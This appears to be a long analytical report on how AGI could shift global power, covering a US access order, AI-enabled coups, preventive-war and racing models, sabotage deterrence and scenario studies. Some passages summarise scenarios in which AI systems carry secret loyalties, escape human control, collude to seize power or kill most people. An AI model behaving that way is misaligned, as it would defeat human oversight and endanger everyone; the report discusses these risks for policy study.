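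The June order's most important effect on the balance of power may have been outside the United States. Within hours, companies and governments in allied countries lost access to two of the best models available because of a decision they had no say in. Washington's control over American AI companies is therefore also a form of control over every country that depends on them. But using that control gives those countries a reason to prefer Chinese models that they can download and keep. Stratfor warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell abroad.

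The order also left a large gap. It covered only access by foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept using both models inside the company. In an intelligence explosion, the most important use of a new model would be AI research, which requires neither customers nor exports.

### How a small group could seize power

The disputes of 2026 were between a company and a government that courts could restrain. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how advanced AI could help a few people escape such restraints, even in an established democracy. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

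Forethought's summary of the paper describes three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law or their institution. Someone could build secret loyalties into an AI system during development, and later users might not detect them. A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattacks. The most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and senior military officers.

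The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three ways to seize power with AI: a military coup, a private group building its own AI-controlled forces, and an elected leader using AI to dismantle checks and balances. The third seems to require the least from AI, since the leader already commands the army and the police and needs only to be able to do without officials who might object.

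No such coup has happened, and the argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields. But the Pentagon dispute involved autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, two of the abilities that would be most useful to an elected leader planning to stay in power by force. Anthropic refused to allow either use. Letting a company veto such uses can protect a country from its own government, but it also gives unelected executives power over national defence.

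Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects set rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Using several suppliers would make it harder for one company to subvert the army. It would do less to stop a head of state, who could give the most sensitive work to the supplier least likely to question it.

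A coup in a leading AI country would probably change how that country behaved abroad. Davidson argues that a small group with obedient AI could block the foreign sales that spread technology. It could overrule citizens who objected to impoverishing other democracies, and might seek dominance for its own sake. It would also face fewer of the political and moral objections that helped restrain American leaders during their nuclear monopoly.

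The group would face disadvantages too. If America's allies cut their ties after a coup, the group would begin with about a quarter of world output instead of the alliance's slight majority. A new regime might also be too busy holding on to power at home to attempt much abroad, at least until AI had replaced the people it could not trust.

### Rivals to the state or national assets

Segal treats the leading companies as geopolitical actors in their own right. He cites the political analyst Ian Bremmer's view that technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, and suggests that they could set technical and safety standards before governments regulate them. He writes that companies with superintelligence could seize power by launching cyberattacks, gaining political influence or designing new weapons.

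Others see the companies as national assets that a government will control when it needs to. China has moved furthest in this direction. Its policy of military-civil fusion speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to its armed forces. The United States has taken over private industries in wartime, as when it ran the railways from 1917 to 1920. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

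The events of 2026 support the second view for the United States, at least while its companies sell similar products and need customers, chips and electricity. The first view fits smaller countries better, since they have little power over foreign AI companies. It could also apply to the United States if a company secretly gained a large lead, because officials can only control what they know about.

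A government that took over an AI company today would get its models and data centres, along with any unpaid computing bills, but it could not force researchers to stay and have good ideas. This gives companies some protection from a takeover. That protection would weaken as AI took over the research, because the seized models could do the researchers' work. The company's executives would also no longer need employees who might resign or warn the public.

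## How rivals might react to a growing lead

A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead in AI can speed up its own work, try to slow the rival's, or seek an agreement. It could also start a preventive war to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Theories of war explain how such a war can happen even when both sides would be better off with a deal, and they suggest that fast shifts in power are more dangerous than slow ones. Nuclear weapons make an open attack by the United States or China on the other's AI industry unlikely. Covert sabotage and careless haste are more plausible, and most proposals for avoiding them depend on checks that nobody yet knows how to do well.

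### Why an expected shift can cause war

War destroys things that both sides value, so some division of whatever they dispute should leave each better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division. They may disagree about who would win, because each side knows its own strength best and has reasons to exaggerate it. Or they may see a good deal but doubt that it would last, because a state that is growing stronger will want better terms later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that this doubt leads to war when a large, rapid shift in power is coming.

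Suppose that two states divide something of fixed value every year, and that a war would give the winner all of it for good. Let q1 be the declining side's chance of winning now and q2 its chance later. Let c be the cost of war as a share of what is at stake, and d the weight that the declining side puts on the future, between 0 and 1. The most the rising side can offer this year is everything. After that, it will offer only what the declining side could still expect to gain by fighting. The declining side therefore fights now if:

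q1 − c > (1 − d) + d(q2 − c)

Suppose two rivals are dividing something worth 1, and the declining side has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before. War now is then worth 0.4 to the declining side. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.1, waiting is worth only 0.1, so it fights. If the chance will fall only to 0.45, waiting is worth 0.415, so it accepts a deal. It fights if the chance will fall below about 0.43. A permanent equal split would give each side 0.5, more than either expects from war, but the rising side would have no reason to honour it after the first year.

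The speed of the shift can determine whether rivals fight. In this example, a fall from 50 to 10 percent in one year leads to war. If the same fall takes eight years, at five percentage points a year, the rising side can always offer enough to keep the peace. AI that packed decades of change into a year or two would prevent this gradual adjustment.

Whether the declining side attacks also depends on the losses it expects from war. It can always give way without fighting, which at worst leaves it with nothing. With the same figures, expected losses above 0.4 of the value at stake rule out a preventive war, however steep the decline. Losses from a nuclear war would exceed that threshold for almost anything a government might hope to save, so the model explains limited attacks on AI better than it explains all-out war.

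The model also assumes that both sides know all these numbers, that war settles the matter permanently, and that states cannot make binding promises. AI could weaken each assumption. War might not settle the matter permanently, since a country that lost its data centres could rebuild them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help states monitor arms agreements, and even commit themselves to keeping them.

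AI will probably make it harder to judge which country is stronger, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. A country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy was already inside its networks. Such misjudgments can prevent a peaceful settlement. Suppose two countries are disputing something worth 1 to each of them, and each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning a war but would lose the equivalent of 0.1 by fighting. Each will then demand at least 0.6 in a settlement, and no division can satisfy both.

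### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could attack without suffering nuclear retaliation. Other states would have reason to act because a rival could dominate them if it controlled a superintelligence, or endanger everyone if it lost control. They could secretly spoil the training of a model, launch cyberattacks or, in Delaney's summary of the proposal in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, physically strike the computing and energy infrastructure that training requires. The expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying for a monopoly.

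Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already approaching this condition, and they want governments to make it more stable. Under their proposal, states would tell each other in advance how they might escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let outsiders see some of the work done in those centres.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) mentions AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium on advanced AI, with signatories willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. An attack under that plan would enforce a rule that many states had accepted, whereas under MAIM each state would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far.

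MIRI explains that deterrence can work only if outsiders can detect and interrupt some level of progress, and if interrupting it actually prevents smarter-than-human AI. Detection is hard because the most important progress may be in software. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would notice 90 percent of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. More than five in six alarms would then be false.

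Even with perfect intelligence on the leader's AI progress, a rival would not know at what point to act. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. As Ord argued, a few months of rapid progress cannot show that an intelligence explosion is under way. A rival might therefore act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over an ordinary product launch if it did not.

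An attack might also achieve little. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) responds to the MAIM proposal. In Mazarr's restatement of its objections, neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, since the largest data centres hold a lot of the computing power. But if research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in Parrack's example, destroying half of a rival's chips would slow its research by only about 30 percent. The attacker would have to destroy three-quarters of the chips to halve the speed, and the rival would still have its algorithms and any copies of its models.

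Rehman and colleagues worry most about escalation. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), they argue, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that the analogy with mutual assured destruction is backwards, because Cold War deterrence was stable when neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first.

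Other critics doubt that governments would act at all, arguing that states might lack the foresight to consider drastic measures against a racing rival. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers, responds to critiques including Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In it, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that national security officials will understand the stakes. They argue that if a state let AI systems design their own successors with hardly any human oversight, even its allies would be alarmed, because they too would suffer if that state lost control of them.

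That reply gives a reason to expect sabotage, but it does not make it a reliable deterrent. A state can fear a rival's project intensely and still not know when to act or how much damage would be enough. Covert sabotage is the most plausible part of the proposal because it needs no public threshold for action. But if the sabotage looks like an accident, it can delay a project without showing its owner that racing leads to punishment.

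### Why an open attack is unlikely

The history of preventive attacks is somewhat reassuring. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it.

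Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Wildeford and Delaney on this point, and a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Many leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack but also less likely to prepare for its dangers. Leaders could become less restrained if they saw that a rival was in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

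China might not want to stop American progress. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy what China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could effectively use an AGI that belonged to a private company.

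The argument that rivals are unlikely to attack is weakest for cheap attacks. A government needs much less reason to try a cheap, deniable cyberattack than to risk an army. Mueller points out that even a tiny chance of success may justify an attack that costs almost nothing. A victim that cannot prove who was responsible will find it difficult to threaten retaliation. The victim might also respond to a small attack with a larger one.

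Data centres can come under attack in wars that have nothing to do with an AI lead. Amazon said drones struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site in Bahrain in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Mueller argues that in a war over Taiwan, either side might likewise attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, so Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

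### The cases for and against racing

In the opening essay of a collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a strategic case for moving fast. She argues that the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have come. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and had crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a faster and more open transition would shorten this period. Governments could follow each other's test results and computing power, and might use AGI to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

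The argument depends on openness, which racing tends to reduce. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. Faster progress would also make power shift faster. In the bargaining model, the proposal might help the two sides agree on who is stronger, but it would make the stronger side's promises harder to trust.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks that fast competition is itself the danger. His essay in the same collection reports that two years before he wrote it, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if their competitors did. Brundage acknowledges that better testing methods explain some of the speed, but argues that if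 they explained all of it, companies would have fixed more of the known problems before release.

The same pressure could lead armed forces into what Brundage calls a flash war, in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do serious harm before any leader understands what is happening. It could also encourage a preventive attack, because the balance of power might seem about to change within weeks. Deterrence between the superpowers became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and military contacts, and an AI race might not leave time for either.

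Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence by using its supporters' own assumptions. Those supporters assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if China's government understood this, it would see an American project as a threat to its survival. Strict secrecy would not solve the problem, because China would keep up if spies could still steal the work and would have more reason to attack if they could not. Gathering the project in a few secure places would also make it easier to destroy.

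They add that the military assumption makes an accident worse, because an AI able to defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. The sudden leap needed for such an advantage would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. This argument works against people who expect a decisive advantage. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual gains, as Mazarr does, and who wants to stay ahead for ordinary economic and military reasons.

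Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) reach a similar conclusion without relying on that assumption. They describe three dangers of a race: the United States might lose, the race might set off a war, and the winner might lose control of its own AI, which could end human control over the future or even human life. Earlier arms races did not carry this last danger, because nuclear weapons have no aims of their own. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

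A race raises the risk of losing control of AI because unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI, so the least cautious developer may finish first. Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each of five independent projects had a 5 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one did would be about 23 percent.

Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for safety work. But if the American lead is only three months, as public models suggest, a short pause could erase it. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead this way, since it has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

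Skeptics question whether there is a race to superintelligence at all. China does not obviously talk or act as if it were in one, and American officials have repeatedly loosened controls on chips that would help it. The skeptics argue that much of the talk of a race comes from American companies that gain from it. Even so, American efforts to win might convince China that the race is real and lead it to start competing.

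### When holding back makes sense

Game theory can show which beliefs would lead two countries to race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each either hold back or accelerate by spending less on safety. The first to build AGI gains A and the other gains B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk of disaster. The temptation to accelerate wins if:

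(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30 percent. Accelerating alone then adds 12 to a country's expected gain, before the shared cost. The table shows what the country can expect if that cost is 10 or 20.

| Shared cost and country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 10, hold back | 70 | 48 |
| Cost 10, accelerate | 72 | 60 |
| Cost 20, hold back | 70 | 38 |
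| Cost 20, accelerate | 62 | 50 |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up with 60 instead of the 70 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. With a cost of 20, each country does better by doing what the other does, so both could safely hold back if they trusted each other.

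How much trust countries need before holding back depends on the payoffs. In this example, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman describe the same kind of choice, which they call a "trust dilemma", but with different payoffs. Each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees even a 12 percent chance that its rival will. Two analysts can therefore agree that countries face a trust dilemma and still disagree about whether holding back is wise.

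Abraham and colleagues' model assumes that the danger is as great with one country accelerating as with two. This favours racing, because holding back does nothing for safety once a rival has started. If the expected harm were instead 20 with one country racing and 40 with two, a country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. They acknowledge that this change would alter the game, as would letting the two countries hold different beliefs about the risk. Such differences seem likely, since even experts disagree widely about the risk.

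Repeated play can make restraint easier, because each country can threaten to race forever if the other cheats. Suppose the cost is 10 and, in every round before AGI arrives, a country earns 5 if both hold back, 3 if both accelerate and 6 if it accelerates alone. This threat deters cheating if AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 90 percent. An agreement may therefore be easier to keep while AGI seems some way off. The threat also requires each side to notice cheating.

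*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its simplest game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but mutual sabotage is the stable result. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. Both models therefore imply that rivals are more likely to cooperate if they come to share a fear of the technology itself. But such models cannot show how dangerous the technology is, because researchers have to choose the numbers that go into them.

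### Preparing for a rival's reaction

A country can also try to make an attack on its AI pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it. The idea comes from the Cold War, when making each side less vulnerable to a first strike also made the rivalry more stable.

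Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for harm from AI. Mazarr does not expect promises alone to overcome the lack of trust, but sees them as a start.

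Resilience has practical limits. Mueller notes that a country pays for most defences in advance, and that an attacker can target whichever part of the industry remains exposed, from power lines to individual researchers. Spreading chips over many sites makes them harder to destroy but gives spies more places to steal a model. Mazarr's plan also depends on gradual progress. If automated research widened a small lead within months, a promise not to attack would become harder to keep when it was most needed.

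Resilience also leaves the main cause of preventive war in place, because the rival still expects to become weaker. Mueller's third approach to preventing attacks, alongside defence and threats of retaliation, is to reward restraint, for example by sharing technology. In the bargaining model, sharing raises q2, the rival's future strength, so it directly addresses the rival's fear of becoming weaker. But it also gives away part of the lead, which the leader may refuse to do.

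A leader gives up less of its advantage by sharing safety research than by sharing capabilities research. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so any state that learns how to prevent this has reason to tell the others. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. But some AI safety methods might also make a rival's models more useful, so safety and capabilities research would not always be easy to separate.

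### What countries without leading AI can do

Most countries cannot win an AI race or safely attack anyone who is in one. But a few, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, have leverage through the chip supply chain. Brundage thinks the small number of suppliers could be a basis for verification, because it makes chips easier to track. These countries could, for example, make sales conditional on buyers reporting where the chips go.

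Countries that supply the chip industry have leverage over the leader, but it works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped selling chip-printing machines, existing data centres would keep running, and a company whose AI was improving its own software fast enough might need no new chips for months. Supplier countries would therefore have to bargain before an intelligence explosion began, perhaps by offering continued supply in return for guaranteed access to the best models. Countries that supply nothing essential can still fall back on open-weight models.

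Control over access to a large market is another source of influence. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to tell military AI from civilian AI, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would have a reason to comply if refusing shut them out of profitable markets. The European Union could contribute a great deal, but the cartel would not work without American and Chinese participation.

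Weaker countries with nuclear weapons might react more dangerously. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a nuclear state that is losing ground might want to automate its launch decisions, and they cite the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation as a precedent. Russia seems the clearest candidate because it has a large arsenal but little advanced AI.

### Talks, pledges and proposed limits

Governments have agreed on little that would restrain a race. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement addressed one route to accidental war but did not limit the development of more powerful AI. Trump said at a meeting with foreign leaders in November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's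 *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Ten days earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, whose rivalry matters most, did not sign.

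A stronger agreement would need verification, and experts disagree about whether that is possible. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to inspect because it would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into each country's military and economic secrets. Today's industry is closer to Vaynman and Volpe's description, since the leading laboratories sell the same models to businesses and armed forces. Brundage adds that outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has, but have much more trouble telling who controls them or what they are used for.

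Some companies have begun to discuss limits among themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is pretraining loss on a different scale.

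Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Companies could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A government setting a threshold for sabotaging a rival would face the same difficulty, and would have to rely on figures that the rival had strong reasons to hide.

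## Scenarios and games: how analysts assess the danger

No country has yet gained or lost power because of AGI, so analysts cannot calculate the danger from past cases. Instead they write scenarios, which are detailed accounts of possible futures, and run wargames, in which people play governments and companies in an invented crisis. Both methods help planners notice their assumptions, but neither can show how likely an outcome is. Nearly all of the most dramatic scenarios begin with automated AI research, and hardly any treat energy as a source of national power. The best known, *AI 2027*, has described the pace of AI progress fairly well so far, but most of its claims about war and world power are still untested.

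### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario works out what would follow if certain assumptions were true. Unlike a forecast, which gives a date or a probability that can be checked against events, a scenario can be useful even if it never happens. For example, a plan to preserve an American lead by restricting chips assumes that the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers will cooperate. A scenario in which they refuse would make that assumption hard to overlook.

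Unlikely scenarios can also deserve attention if the harm would be great enough. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue in *AI National Security Scenarios* that governments would be irresponsible to have no plan for AGI or superintelligence, even if it had only a 5 percent chance of arriving within five years. That is a good reason to prepare, but a scenario is still not a prediction. Readers can easily confuse the two because a list of scenarios may give as much space to an unlikely future as to a probable one.

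### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, drew on assumption-based planning, which RAND described in 1993. Planners using this method list the assumptions behind a plan, ask which could fail, and choose signposts that would give early warning. The team assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. They reviewed existing research, drafted a few scenarios, discussed them with 26 AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and then rewrote them. They deliberately chose scenarios with large effects over likely ones.

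The interviewees often said the outcome would depend on how many actors could develop AGI. The final set of scenarios therefore considers both a close race between several developers and a single clear leader, and combines each with four outcomes. AGI could strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries or weaken both, or governments could halt its development.

The United States gains in "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" and "The New '90s". In the first, companies in several countries build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and deny their rivals chips. In the second, AI is better at finding security flaws than fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of AI development. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it, and the US government decides who gets access.

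China gains in the scenarios "Cold War 2" and "Authoritarian Advantage". In "Cold War 2", China gains because both sides end up with roughly equal AGI and the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Both countries deploy autonomous weapons and hardly cooperate on safety. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China uses AGI more widely, replaces low-skilled workers with robots and sells surveillance systems abroad, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. Pavel and colleagues add that AGI might give dictators the honest advice that their subordinates are afraid to give.

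Both countries lose power in "The Wild Frontier", where cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and political radicals, and states exhaust themselves responding. They also lose power in "The AGI Coup", where a few companies rush to deploy systems they cannot control, and those systems cooperate to take power.

The last two scenarios describe a halt in AGI development. In "The Corked Bottle", a serious accident leads to a treaty that restricts AGI and lets inspectors monitor data centres. Inspections are patchy and both great powers secretly continue development, so the treaty slows it more than it stops it. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears permanent decline and takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor, but note that China has nuclear weapons and much closer ties to the world economy than Japan had.

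Because the assumptions are explicit, analysts can compare some of them with events. "The New '90s" requires a lead of more than a year, but most measures put Chinese models three to eight months behind. "The Wild Frontier" requires advanced chips to be widely available, but so far models have spread much more than chips. The coalition scenario depends on trust between allies, which Washington strained in June 2026 when it cut them off from two leading models. "Cold War 2" fits events best, with two leading countries, expensive development and little cooperation, although the United States still has five to nine times as much computing power as China.

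### Scenarios from Canada, Europe and Washington

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe its scenarios for 2030, which combine five speeds of AI progress, high or low human control, and one, two or many leading developers. From the 30 possible combinations, they selected five, favouring extreme futures that governments tend to neglect.

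In "AI Stall", AI hardly improves after 2026, but its spread still transforms economies. In "Precarious Precipice", AI comes close to AGI, and the countries that adopt it fastest overtake others. The other three scenarios involve artificial superintelligence (ASI). Two or more companies or states control it in "Hypercompetition", one does in "Hyperpower", and nobody does in "Rogue ASI". Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider it highly unrealistic that people could control superintelligence so soon, but they include the possibility because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

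They divide their advice into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. They think governments may need to begin both at once because the stakes are so high. But some of the bets conflict. In "AI Stall", governments would need to remove regulations that slow adoption, while in "Precarious Precipice" they may need international limits on adoption. A government could prepare for both scenarios but not fully carry out both bets, so it would still have to judge which future was more likely.

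*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios that differ mainly in whether AI-automated research brings rapid progress and whether one actor dominates. Each scenario has two endings, which shows how much one event can change the outcome. In "Plateau", companies run short of good training data in 2026 and investors lose interest. In one ending, progress stays slow and people get used to cheap, modest AI. In the other, a new training method works, a rival releases a similar open-weight model, and outsiders remove its safeguards, leading to a wave of automated hacking. In "Big AI", a few companies control AI so completely that even governments may be unable to challenge them.

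*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets out mechanisms by which Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. The paper argues that this question has received less rigorous attention than whether anyone will achieve AGI. Mechanisms are easier to test than scenarios because evidence can weaken one without affecting the others, while a scenario fails if any necessary step does. But a list of mechanisms may not show how they would interact in a crisis.

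### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) aims to be accurate, so it is a forecast as well as a scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, an invented American company called OpenBrain automates its AI research. China steals one of its models in early 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, neither country slows down. AI systems design weapons and robot factories for both sides, then kill nearly everyone once they no longer need people. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pauses long enough to build AI it can control, which leaves a small group of American officials and executives with enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

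### Which routes to power the scenarios use

The table compares 17 scenarios and endings. The route to power is the main way in which somebody gains an advantage.

| Scenario | AI progress | Leaders | Main route to power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: Multilateral Coalition | Reaches AGI | Several | Adoption and chip controls | America and allies gain |
| RAND: Cold War 2 | Reaches AGI | Two | Weapons | Rough parity |
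| RAND: The Wild Frontier | AGI and superintelligence | Many | Cyberattacks and other misuse | States weaken |
| RAND: The Corked Bottle | Slowed by treaty | Two | Secret AI research | Unstable truce |
| RAND: The New '90s | Reaches AGI | United States | Research in many fields | America dominates |
| RAND: Authoritarian Advantage | Reaches AGI | China | Adoption, robotics and surveillance | China gains |
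| RAND: The AGI Coup | Accelerates past human level | A few companies | AI research | AI takes power |
| RAND: Mushroom Cloud Computing | Approaches AGI | United States | Chip controls, then force | Risk of war |
| CIGI: AI Stall | Stops near 2026 level | Many | Adoption and autonomous weapons | Uneven growth |
| CIGI: Precarious Precipice | Fast, but short of AGI | Many | Adoption, helped by robotics | Fast adopters gain |
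| CIGI: Hypercompetition | Superintelligence by 2030 | Two or more | AI research and weapons | Stalemate or war |
| CIGI: Hyperpower | Superintelligence by 2030 | One | AI research | Possible global tyranny |
| CIGI: Rogue ASI | Superintelligence by 2030 | AI itself | AI research, then robotics | Humans lose control |
| CFG: Plateau | Slows in 2026 | Many | None, or cyberattacks | Calm or disorder |
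| CFG: Big AI | Capable agents that need oversight | A few companies | Control of computing power | Companies gain |
| AI 2027: race | Superintelligence in 2027 | United States, then China | AI research, robotics and weapons | AI takes power |
| AI 2027: slowdown | Superintelligence after a pause | United States | AI research, robotics and weapons | A small American group gains |

Energy is not the main route in any of them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list electricity generation and storage among the variables they mostly left out. That omission makes sense for a scenario that ends in 2027, since new power stations take years to build. It matters more in scenarios that run to 2030 or beyond, when China's electricity supply could become a strong advantage.

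The scenarios treat robotics unevenly. Industrial robots are important in only one of RAND's scenarios. In "Precarious Precipice", millions of humanoid robots are working by 2030, although IDC expects companies to ship only about half a million that year. None of the scenarios works through the possibility that an American company builds AGI first but China gains more from it because of its factories.

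The scenarios often feature weapons but include little about the years needed to test them, manufacture them and train people to use them. The superintelligence scenarios also tend to assume away nuclear deterrence. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, anyone with a controllable superintelligence would have "effective omnipotence" over anyone without one. Fearon's arguments about hidden weapons and unpredictable defenders contradict that claim, so "Hyperpower" shows what might happen if the claim were true but is not evidence that one country would dominate.

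The choice of experts probably affects which futures analysts consider. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed mainly AI specialists, who may pay too much attention to technology and share the same blind spots. All four of their outcomes also centre on the United States and its adversaries. They considered another outcome, in which both sides gain equally at everyone else's expense, but merged it into the others because one side would usually gain more. That outcome could matter more to India, Brazil or the European Union than which superpower came first.

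Cass-Beggs and da Mota skip AGI because they think superintelligence would follow almost immediately. They therefore don't consider a scenario in which AI stays near human level for several years. Factories, workers and rates of adoption would matter most then, so the omission biases the analysis in favour of whoever leads in AI research.

### What players do in wargames

Wargames, unlike the formal games that Root solves mathematically, involve real people, who can bluff, panic or try something the designers never considered. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge helped develop, teams play governments and AI companies, mostly American and Chinese. They choose which technologies to research, and can negotiate, spy on one another or attack. Facilitators decide the outcomes, partly by rolling dice.

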